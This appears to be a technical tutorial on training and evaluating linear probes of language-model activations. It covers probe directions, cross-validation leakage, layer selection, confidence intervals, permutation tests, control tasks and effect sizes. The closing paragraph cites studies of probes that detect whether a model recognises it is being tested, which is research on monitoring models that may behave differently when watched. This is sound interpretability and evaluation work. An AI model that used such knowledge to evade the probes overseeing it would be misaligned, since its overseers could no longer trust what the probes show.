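*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how Meta's Llama 2 models represent true and false statements, describes a case where a trained probe and the mean difference point in different directions. Suppose that a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and that the two are not at right angles. If the feature varies across the statements but is equally common in true and false ones, it cancels out of the difference between their average activations, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a different direction. If the statements are separable, it converges to the maximum-margin separator, which tilts away from the unrelated feature because variation in that feature would bring some true and false statements closer together along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark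 stress that this happens even when no other feature is correlated with truth.

The worked example has the same structure. Its covariance matrix matches that of a length feature that points along (1, 1) and varies from text to text, plus a little independent noise in each coordinate. Projecting onto (1, −1), which is at right angles to the length feature, would remove its influence completely. LDA rotates the probe 39 of the 45 degrees toward that direction, because rotating it further would add more noise than it removes.

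Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression agrees with LDA under ideal conditions. The two groups must have bell-shaped spreads with the same covariance matrix, and there must be unlimited data. The reason is that the log of the odds that a text is warm depends on the difference between two squared distances, one from each average. When the covariances are equal, the squared terms in *h* cancel and leave

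*log-odds = v · S⁻¹h + constant*

Logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the coordinates, so with enough data its weights converge to *S⁻¹v*. If one group is more spread out than the other, as might happen when cold texts range from curt to abusive, the squared terms in the log-odds don't cancel and the two methods can give different directions.

In practice, different kinds of probe are often about equally accurate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares four: logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest margin), the mean difference and a small neural network. Each was trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones. From Llama 2 13B Chat upwards, the differences between probes were negligible, but the differences between models were large. Every probe failed on all six topics with the smallest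 model, Llama 2 7B, and succeeded on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

Two probes can be equally accurate and still find different directions. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared logistic regression with LEACE, a method designed to remove a concept from activations. They used both to find gender in the activations of BERT, an older language model, on short biographies. Each method picked out a small set of directions that predicted gender as well as the full activations did. New classifiers could barely predict gender after the LEACE directions were removed, but they still did well after the logistic regression directions were removed.

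Likewise, in the worked example, a new probe can still label 68% of texts correctly after the LDA direction is removed from every activation. Removing the mean-difference direction instead leaves only the second coordinate, and no linear probe can then do better than guessing. So it would be wrong to call an accurate probe's direction the only place where a model stores warmth.

### Reading a trait and describing it

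Brain researchers found earlier that a linear model can give a large weight to a measurement that contains none of the signal it is meant to detect. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the example of two measurement channels, one recording a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the other recording only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so both get weights of equal size. These weights are fine for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because only the accuracy of the reading matters, but a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

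LDA gives the best linear rule for predicting the label from the activation, while the mean difference describes how the activation changes, on average, when the label changes. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the two methods as regressions in opposite directions. Regressing the labels on the activations gives a classifier, and regressing each coordinate of the activations on the labels gives the mean difference. The second regression also works for graded scores, using the covariance between each coordinate and the score.

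Haufe and colleagues convert a classifier's weights into a description of the signal. For a single direction, this means multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix *S*. In the worked example, *S* times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which lies along the mean difference again.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction in image classifiers. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp in the corner of a photograph, and compared a network's activations for the same image with and without the feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three sets of images, a support vector machine better separated images with the feature from those without it, but the mean difference was closer to the change in activations that the feature caused. The test somewhat favours the mean difference, because that change is itself a difference between activations. Still,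 the agreement was not guaranteed, because the researchers estimated both directions from ordinary groups of images, not from these matched pairs.

They also showed that a classifier's weights depend on the scale of the coordinates. When they multiplied the values of one coordinate by 1,000, its logistic regression weight shrank in proportion, even though that coordinate contained the whole signal. Rescaling the coordinates before training brought the support vector machine's direction closer to the true one, but the mean difference was still closer. A small weight in a warmth probe is therefore no evidence that the coordinate is only weakly related to warmth.

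The mean difference does not always describe a trait better, though. It is accurate in the worked example because warm and cold texts are equally long. If the warm texts were slightly longer, adding (0.5, 0.5) to the difference and making it (2.5, 0.5), the mean-difference direction would turn 11 degrees towards length. The LDA direction would become (1, −0.71), turning only 3 degrees, because length varies a lot within each group and LDA discounts it. LDA does not discount a feature that hardly varies within the groups. If every warm text ends with an exclamation mark and every cold one with a full stop, LDA gives the punctuation a very large weight because it separates the groups almost perfectly.

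### Which direction to use

With few texts, the mean difference is usually the safer choice. Twenty texts in each group vary around their averages in at most 38 directions, so for a model with 4,096 coordinates the matrix *S* has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of *S*, and the larger the constant, the closer the result is to the mean difference. Logistic regression with a penalty is a similar compromise, but Pahde and colleagues found that with little data, a classifier's direction was sensitive to the chosen penalty strength and even to the random seed.

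In theory, no single penalty is best for all data. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) discusses an earlier finding that an infinitely strong penalty is best, however many texts there are, for two bell-shaped groups that are equal in size and equally spread in all directions. For such groups, the mean difference is the ideal direction. When extreme values are more common, the paper finds that the best penalty is finite and depends on the amount of data. Wang and Thrampoulidis identify conditions under which using no penalty works best. Activations with a few very large coordinates are unlikely to meet the conditions for an infinite penalty, and the variance-scaled direction is a reasonable option for them when texts are scarce.

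With thousands of texts and correlated features, LDA or logistic regression should classify better, as long as the new texts resemble the old ones. Marks and Tegmark follow this rule in their own tests. They apply the covariance correction to held-out statements from the dataset they trained on, and use the plain mean difference on other datasets. The worked example shows why. Suppose that the averages and variances stay the same in a new set of texts, but the correlation between the two coordinates changes:

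| Correlation in the new texts | Mean-difference accuracy | LDA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 84% | 95% |
| 0 | 84% | 78% |
| −0.8 | 84% | 72% |

LDA's advantage comes entirely from the correlation, so it becomes a disadvantage when the correlation disappears. A probe trained on short invented messages and then applied to long conversations could easily have this problem.

There is a good argument for using the mean difference to change a model's behaviour. Adding (2, 0) to the average cold activation, (1, 1), gives the average warm one, (3, 1). To raise the LDA score by the same amount with the LDA direction, one adds (1.22, −0.98), which gives (2.22, 0.02). The score now equals that of the average warm text, but the first coordinate has moved only 61% of the way, and the second has moved even though warm and cold texts have the same average there. In Marks and Tegmark's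 experiments, adding the mean difference usually changed the models' true-or-false answers more than adding the logistic regression direction did, which fits this argument.

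## Reading cross-validated accuracy

With either method, researchers usually report *accuracy*, the share of texts labeled correctly. A warmth probe could reach 97% accuracy because it detects warmth well, because the sample was small and the result was lucky, or because the researcher made a mistake in dividing the texts.

### Why accuracy on the training texts means nothing

A probe can label its own training texts perfectly without picking up anything about warmth. Take three points in a plane that don't lie on one line. There are eight ways to label them warm or cold, and for every one of them a straight line can separate the two groups. With four points this can fail, because no line separates the corners of a square if opposite corners share a label. In general, if activations have *d* coordinates, a probe can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points in general position (no three on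 a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The probe has *d* weights and a constant to adjust, and it needs to satisfy one equation per text:

*β · hᵢ + b = yᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is 1 for warm and −1 for cold. With at most *d* + 1 such texts, there is always a solution. A probe on 4,096 coordinates can therefore fit 4,097 labels that came from tossing a coin.

The mean difference has the same problem, even though it has no weights to adjust. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates and 20 texts per group, the chance error in the difference had a length of about 20. Suppose the activations are pure noise and the labels are arbitrary, so the difference consists entirely of this error. Each text contributed to its own group's average, so the direction points slightly towards every "warm" text and away from every "cold" one. The groups are about 20 standard deviations apart along this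 direction, so it classifies all 40 texts correctly, but it would do no better than chance on new texts.

Probes can overfit real activations too. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes for gender, race, religion and age on six language models. In one kind of dataset, 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute and the rest had random labels. The probes' AUC was still close to 1 on the training sentences, but between 0.67 and 0.73 on held-out sentences.

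### Five-fold cross-validation

To avoid this problem, researchers score a probe only on texts that played no part in its training. When texts are scarce, setting aside a large test set leaves too few for training, so researchers often use cross-validation. For example, 15 matched pairs like the two sentences about Ruth and her neighbour give 30 texts. The researcher divides the pairs into five groups of three, called *folds*. They train a probe and set its threshold on four folds (24 texts), then use it to label the six texts in the fifth. They repeat this with each of the other folds left out, so every text gets one label from a probe trained without it. If 29 of the 30 labels are right, the cross-validated accuracy is 97%.

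The procedure produces five probes with slightly different directions. Usually the researcher then trains a sixth on all 30 texts and uses that one. The 97% is therefore an estimate of how well the training method works with 24 texts, and nobody has tested the final direction. This is rarely a serious problem, since a probe trained on more texts should do at least as well. Leaking information about the test texts into the training is a more serious problem.

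### Related texts in different folds

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used questions that each came in two versions, one with a passage that supports the known answer and one with a passage that contradicts it. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B was 24%, far worse than guessing, because many test texts were near-copies of a training text with the opposite label. Accuracy was 56% when Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split.

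The sentences about Ruth would cause the same problem. If the training set contains only "When the new neighbour knocked, Ruth asked her in", labelled "warm", then the neighbour and the knock count as evidence of warmth, and the probe is likely to mislabel the sentence in which Ruth sends her away. Splitting matched pairs between training and test sets can therefore lower the score, while splitting related texts that share a label usually raises it. If seven of Deas and McKeown's ten "friendly and meticulous" messages are in the training set, a probe could label the other three correctly from the topics such users tend to ask about.

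The remedy is *grouped folds*, which keep all the texts from one pair, template or trait word in the same fold. How much this changes the measured performance depends on the design. Hai and Li compared grouped and random folds on the same data and found that random folds raised the AUC by at most 0.011. Every template in their data appeared equally often with both labels, so identifying the template did not help a probe guess the label. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors on many variants of the same problems, and its results with the two kinds of fold agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. Grouping by trait word matters more than grouping by template, because every "friendly" message is warm and a probe that can pick out those messages can label them all correctly. As Hai and Li point out, a researcher can run both versions and use the gap as a measure of leakage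 that takes little extra work.

The groups can also be broader. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, and the AUC stayed above 0.91 whichever type was held out. A warmth researcher could similarly train on words for sociability and test on words for morality. The right grouping depends on the claim. If a probe is supposed to work in new situations, for example, whole situations should be left out of its training data.

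### Choosing the layer

Testing probes at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances at a good score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 90% at every layer. The chance that it labels all 30 texts correctly at a given layer is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the layers were independent, the chance of a perfect score on at least one layer would be 75%, so a researcher who reported the best layer would usually report 100%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower.

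Choosing a layer by its test score inflates results by amounts that vary a lot between studies. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer this way, instead of by its score on separate validation data, raised the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the chosen layer beat the model's last layer. For the language models in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the average inflation on each task was only 0.001 to 0.019. Researchers can't know in advance which of these results a new study will resemble.

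*Nested cross-validation* removes the problem. With the 15 pairs, the researcher sets aside the first fold and runs a smaller cross-validation on the other 12 pairs at every layer. They choose the layer with the best result, train a probe there on all 12 pairs, and then use it to classify the first fold. They repeat this for the other four folds. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the score again measures the procedure rather than one probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 50 outer splits to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, and got an average AUC of 0.881.

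*Character Information in Language Models* describes a version of nested cross-validation that needs less compute. It uses three folds and chooses the layer for each fold by the scores on the other two. The test fold still affects this choice, because the probes that produced those two scores were trained partly on it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost no difference between nested and ordinary cross-validation for Qwen2-7B (0.905 and 0.910), and an ordinary score lower than the nested one for GPT-2 Large. But the ordinary runs used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring number, so the comparison does not show that picking the best score is harmless.

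An untouched test set is simpler when there are enough texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validating on the training texts, keeping each pair in the same fold, and then measured performance on separate datasets. If a researcher sees a poor result on the test set, changes the layer and tries again, the test set is no longer untouched, because it has helped choose the layer.

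### Preparing the data

Many researchers standardise activations before training by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these statistics from all 30 texts, the test texts influence the training. The effect is usually small because standardising doesn't use the labels. Researchers can easily avoid it by calculating the statistics from the training part of each fold and applying them to the rest, as *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) does.

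Steps that use the labels inflate accuracy far more when they are fitted on all the texts. The worst mistake is to compute the mean-difference direction from all the texts and cross-validate only the threshold. In the noise example, this would give a "cross-validated" accuracy of 100%, because the two groups of texts, 40 in total, are already 20 standard deviations apart along that direction. The researcher has to repeat every fitted step using only the training set in each fold, including computing the direction, choosing the penalty and removing any components.

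### How uncertain the number is

Even with no leakage, 29 out of 30 is a small sample. The usual formula for a 95% interval takes the observed accuracy, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails for a perfect score, where the estimated error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The *Wilson interval* instead contains every true accuracy *p* that is compatible with the observed share *p̂*:

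*|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)*

If a probe classifies all 30 texts correctly, *p̂* is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives 1 − *p* ≤ 3.84*p*/30, so *p* is at least 0.886. The probe may still be wrong on about one in nine new texts.

| Correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
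| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 290 of 300 | 97% | 94% to 98% |

These intervals assume that the texts are independent and that the researcher chose the layer in advance. If the probe always classifies both members of a pair correctly or both incorrectly, 30 texts contain only as much information as 15 independent ones, and the lower limit for a perfect score falls from 89% to 80%. If the texts come from five scenarios, as Cadile's training pairs did, and the probe is always right or always wrong on a whole scenario, the lower limit is 57%. Real texts will be somewhere between full independence and these extremes.

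Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds reduces the effect of chance in how the texts are split, but it adds no new texts. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on noise, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. When they treated five repeats as five independent experiments, the test gave a false positive 22 to 37% of the time.

They also found that a cross-validated AUC varies more than the textbook formula allows. For a single test set with *n₁* warm and *n₂* cold texts, the standard deviation of the AUC under guessing is

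*σ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))*

In cross-validation, each text also helps train the probes that score the others. This raised the standard deviation of the AUC by 17 to 31% in Hai and Li's valid simulations, so they multiply *σ* by 1.4. With 15 texts in each group, *σ* is 0.107 before the correction, and an AUC must exceed 0.68 to be better than chance at the 5% level. With the correction, it must exceed 0.75.

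### What to compare the accuracy with

The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is guessing, which gives 50% on average when there are as many warm texts as cold ones. If 70 of 100 texts are warm, labeling every text warm gives 70%. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the accuracy on warm texts and the accuracy on cold texts, so that labeling every text warm gives 50%.

A *permutation test* shows what the whole procedure would score if the labels meant nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, trains new probes, records the cross-validated accuracy, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If *k* of *B* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the *p*-value is

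*p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)*

The researcher's whole analysis, including the choice of layer, has to be repeated for each shuffle of the labels. With 30 texts, 32 independent layers and meaningless labels, the best layer would reach 70% or more about half the time, so that score would be unremarkable. The shuffles should also preserve the structure of the data, which for matched pairs means randomly swapping the labels within each pair.

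*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

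Retraining a probe for each of thousands of label shuffles can be slow, but *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a shortcut for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations and the folds. The same matrix therefore works for every shuffle, and each shuffle needs only one multiplication. With 1,000 items in each group, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds at one layer, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for retraining.

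A direction that comes from other data needs a different comparison, with random directions, because the researcher doesn't retrain it. Yen took probes trained on the question-answering examples and applied them to a task in which Qwen2.5-7B split biographies with one altered year into separate claims, sometimes restoring the true year. The probe at the last layer distinguished restored years from copied ones with an AUC of 0.98. But 95% of random directions at that layer had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so scores such as 0.84 at other layers meant little. After correcting for the 21 layers, only the last one beat random directions, and it no longer did when the random directions had the same covariance as the claims' activations. A warmth direction applied to a new set of conversations needs this kind of test, since random directions will not all score near 0.5.

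A classifier that doesn't use the model can show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the text alone. A *bag-of-words* classifier, for example, uses only the number of times each word appears in a text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares one with probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. The probes got 94% of ordinary requests right, and the bag-of-words classifier got 83%. On requests with misleading wording, the probes got 60% and the bag-of-words classifier got 39%. Most of the accuracy on ordinary requests was therefore available from word counts, but the probes' 11-point lead needs another explanation. Length is an even simpler baseline. In the study of code correctness, prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the activations lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.881 to 0.842. Length is worth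 checking for Deas and McKeown's messages too, since the warm ones were longer.

A probe's high accuracy can owe little to what the model learned in training. An *untrained network*, which has the same architecture but random weights, still mixes together information about the words in a text, and a probe can often use that information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, untrained networks matched or beat trained ones for half of the models on sleep and emotion tasks.

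Some researchers measure separability without training a probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculated how many randomly chosen dimensions are needed, on average, to keep two groups separable. As a model worked through logic puzzles, true and false results became easy to separate just before the model wrote them down, and harder again soon afterwards. Probe accuracy stayed high long after that, so it did not show this change.

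### Control tasks and selectivity

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. The label stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by learning which word goes with which label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

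| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), which suggests that it relied less on word identity there.

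A control task can test whether a warmth probe could be relying on the trait words used to produce the messages. It gives each trait word a random label, so that all "friendly" messages might be A and all "generous" ones B. If a probe did as well on this task as on warmth, it could be identifying the words. Ordinary shuffling can't test for this, because it gives every text its own random label, which leaves nothing to carry over from training to test texts and keeps held-out accuracy near chance. The control task works only if messages from the same word are in both the training and test sets. With folds grouped by trait word, control accuracy should fall to chance, and the accuracy on warmth would already exclude this kind of memorisation.

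Low selectivity is a reason to look for memorisation, but it doesn't prove that a probe relied on it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated the most selective scored 74% on a control task, which made it look the least selective. The paper concluded that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information needed to predict them. A control task requires only the identity of each word, which the activations contain.

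### What a low accuracy shows

Low accuracy is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the trait, because it shows only that one kind of probe, with a certain number of texts, failed at a particular layer and position. The Othello probes for "black" and "white" did badly because the model represented "mine" and "yours" instead. Accuracy also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues mention a set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

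Accuracy can also be low because most of the texts contain no sign of the trait. Hai and Li got an AUC of 1.0 when every sentence mentioned the attribute. When only 30% did, even a perfect probe could not have exceeded 0.755. If one sentence is drawn from each group, there is a 49% chance that neither mentions the attribute, in which case the probe can do no better than chance. There is a 51% chance that at least one does, which is enough to rank them correctly. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.51 × 1 = 0.755. A warmth probe would face a similar limit on everyday messages, many of which are neither warm nor cold.

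A small test can easily miss a real effect. With 30 independent texts, a probe needs 20 correct labels to beat guessing at the 5% level. If its true accuracy is 65%, it will get fewer than 20 right about half the time. A more flexible probe is unlikely to help with so few texts. In Hai and Li's 72 comparisons, two kinds of nonlinear probe usually did worse than the linear one. A low score may also be due to a bug. One of Yen's probes on Mistral-7B scored 0.53 because the software had inserted the start-of-text token twice.

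### A result that depended on the baseline

Braun studied benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. The idea was to train probes to separate suspect questions from similar ones that the model had not seen. As with warmth, a probe will use any difference between the two groups of texts, so the researcher has to work out how much of its accuracy comes from differences unrelated to contamination.

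Braun first tried subtracting the accuracy of a classifier that used only surface features from the probe's accuracy. In simulations without contamination, the test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so 3% of the time with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features, the surface-feature classifier had more weights to estimate from the same number of items, so it became less accurate and the probe looked better by comparison.

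The next version compared layers with one another. It gave the accuracy *Aₗ* at each layer a weight *wₗ*, with weights that add up to zero, so a baseline *B* that is the same for every layer cancels out:

*Σ wₗ(Aₗ − B) = Σ wₗAₗ − B Σ wₗ = Σ wₗAₗ*

This tests whether accuracy rises through the model's layers. Surface differences can also become easier to read in later layers, and when Braun simulated this, false alarms reached 72%. In a second simulator, which was more like a real residual stream, accuracy fell with depth and the test could no longer detect contamination. Braun therefore split the unsuspected questions into two halves that differed in a surface feature, measured how well probes separated the halves at each layer, and subtracted the result. False alarms fell from 72% to 5%, and stayed between 3 and 8% in the second simulator.

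Estimating this new baseline from half as many items raised the false-alarm rate from 7% to 22% in the first simulator. Resampling the items without retraining the probe gave a false-alarm rate of up to 9%, compared with about 2% for shuffling the labels and retraining.

Braun then tried the method on real models. One popular dataset divides texts into two groups by date, and a classifier with no access to the model could tell the groups apart with 86% accuracy, so Braun drew no conclusion from it. For a better test, Braun used models whose developers had deliberately added a random selection of test questions to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. The same kind of classifier scored only 51% here. For each number of copies, Braun ran one test on the full records and one on the questions alone. One of the tests with 7 copies gave *p* = 0.0075, which would normally count as a clear detection,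 but the two tests with 50 copies gave 0.21 and 0.08.

The permutation test treated the subtracted baseline as exact, although it depended on a random split. When Braun repeated the split eight times in each test, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the shuffled results. Adding random error of this size to the shuffled results raised *p* from 0.0075 to 0.0745, which no longer counted as a detection. The new value is approximate because it relies on only eight splits and assumes that the baseline's error is normally distributed and independent of the rest.

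The same mistake can make a warmth probe look better than a bag-of-words classifier. Suppose the probe labels 29 of 30 texts correctly and the classifier labels 25. Both scores come from the same 30 texts and are equally uncertain, so the comparison should use the texts that only one of them labeled correctly. If there are five such texts for the probe and one for the classifier, the chance of a split at least this favorable to the probe, assuming the two are equally accurate, is the chance of at least five heads in six coin tosses. That is 11%, so these texts don't show that the probe is better. Treating 25 out of 30 as the classifier's exact accuracy would give a misleading 3%, the chance of scoring 29 or more at that rate.

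## Reading the effect size

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, reflects how far apart the scores of the two groups of texts are. Accuracy only counts how many texts fall on the right side of a threshold, so a text just past the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it. Researchers use *d* to compare layers and models, including ones with the same accuracy. But a high *d* can come from the choice of texts, or from scoring the same texts that defined the direction.

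### From effect size to accuracy

Suppose that the warm texts' projections have an average of *m₁* and a standard deviation of *s₁*, and that the cold texts' projections have *m₂* and *s₂*. For groups of equal size, the effect size is

*d = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)*

When the groups differ in size, the textbook formula (Poldrack, 2020, *Statistical Thinking for the 21st Century*) gives more weight to the variance of the larger group.

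If the warm scores average 7, the cold ones average 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then *d* is 3. The threshold halfway between the averages is 5.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations from each. If the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 93% of them are on the correct side. In general, for normal distributions with equal spreads,

*accuracy = Φ(d/2)*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

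For the AUC, draw one warm and one cold text at random and subtract the cold score from the warm one. The result averages 3. Its standard deviation is √2, because both scores vary. The warm text scores higher whenever the result is positive, so

*AUC = Φ(d/√2)*

Hai and Li give an equivalent formula for projections on any direction in a model's activations. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the formula for medical predictions and showed that it also holds for normal distributions with unequal spreads. When they used age to predict which of 9,298 heart attack patients would die within 30 days, the formula gave an AUC of 0.760, and the actual AUC was 0.759. In their simulations, the formula was least accurate for a strongly skewed distribution.

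| *d* | Accuracy | AUC | Chance of labelling 30 out of 30 texts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 13% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 50% |

### When accuracy reaches 100%

A probe with a *d* of 4 has a 50% chance of a perfect score on 30 texts, and one with a *d* of 6 has a 96% chance, so a perfect score doesn't show which of the two a probe has. The AUC has the same ceiling. With 15 warm and 15 cold texts there are 225 pairs, so the highest AUC below 1 is 224/225, or 0.996. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) converts AUC back into an effect size by inverting the formula. An AUC of 0.996 then gives a *d* of about 3.7, but an AUC of 1 gives infinity. Calculating *d* directly from the scores avoids this problem.

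The difference matters when the texts are harder to classify. Suppose the gap between warm and cold is half as large in everyday messages as in the test texts, with the same spread. A probe with a *d* of 4 on the test texts drops to 2, and its accuracy falls to 84%. A probe with a *d* of 8 drops to 4 and still gets 98% right, although both probes probably scored perfectly or nearly so on the original test.

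### Why 0.8 isn't large here

Many textbooks call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, and *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) describes how he chose them. Cohen meant a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", and one of his examples was the difference in height between groups of people. He put small and large at equal distances on either side, and warned that the words are relative to the field and the research method. The values vary even within psychology, and *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* lists 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology.

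A warmth probe with a *d* of 0.8, a "large" effect, has an accuracy of 66%, so it would mislabel about one text in three. An effect of that size could still be important in a study of people, who differ for many reasons that a psychologist can't control. But a researcher who builds a contrastive set chooses texts because they differ in the trait, then uses those texts to choose the direction that best shows the difference between their averages. Both choices raise *d*.

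### Cadile's empathy directions

Cadile's study of empathy published enough numbers to work out *d*. Of its 50 generated pairs, 35 defined the directions and 15 tested them. The pairs came from the same five scenarios, so the test texts were new responses to familiar situations. Cadile averaged activations over each text's tokens at five layers of three models: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, and Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had removed its safety training. These are the results for Phi-3, with *d* calculated from the published gaps and standard deviations:

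| Layer | Gap between averages | Standard deviations (empathic, non-empathic) | *d* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.61 | 0.78, 1.13 | 2.7 | 0.991 |
| 12 | 5.20 | 1.25, 1.43 | 3.9 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 9.44 | 2.60, 2.84 | 3.5 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 18.66 | 5.56, 6.25 | 3.2 | 0.973 |
| 24 | 35.75 | 11.38, 12.80 | 3.0 | 0.960 |

After layer 12, the spread grows faster than the gap, so *d* falls by about a quarter by layer 24. Comparing raw gaps between models is also misleading. At layer 8, Dolphin's gap was only 0.70 and Qwen's was 5.41, but Dolphin had the larger *d* (2.5 versus 1.7). Effect sizes can also distinguish layers with the same AUC. Dolphin's AUC was 0.996 at both layer 8 and layer 12, while its *d* rose from 2.5 to 3.4.

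These values are rough. With 15 texts in each group, the standard error of a *d* near 3.9 is about 0.6, so the ranking of Phi-3's layers could change with new texts. The scores also don't always follow a normal distribution. If they did, Qwen's *d* of 1.9 at layer 20 would give an AUC of about 0.92, but the actual AUC was 0.991. A few extreme scores could explain the difference, since a very empathic response that scores far above the others increases the standard deviation and can lower *d* without changing the AUC. A plot of the 30 scores would show such outliers more clearly than either number.

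Cadile also scored Phi-3's test texts along 100 random directions at layer 12. The directions' AUCs averaged 0.50, as expected, but had a standard deviation of 0.24 and a 95th percentile of 0.857. A probe with an AUC of 0.85 on these texts would therefore not beat random directions at the 5% level, despite a *d* of about 1.5. Cadile's target for a successful probe was only 0.75. The empathy direction's AUC of 1 did beat the 95th percentile. Cadile reports that it was 2.09 standard deviations above the random average, which is the highest any probe could have scored because an AUC can't exceed 1. The number of random directions that also reached 1 would be more informative.

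A random direction can separate empathic texts from others because the two groups differ in many ways, and the direction picks up a small share of the difference between their averages. It picks up a similarly small share of the variation within the groups, and because *d* is the ratio of the two, the small shares largely cancel. If the separation came only from chance in the sample of texts, the standard deviation of the AUCs would be about 0.11. A standard deviation of 0.24 is roughly what to expect if the two averages are as far apart as a typical text is from its own group's average.

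Results depend on the texts used. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that show whether a model recognises a test. On 100 test prompts and 100 real conversations, random directions stayed close to an AUC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied the same subject with different texts and found that directions with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

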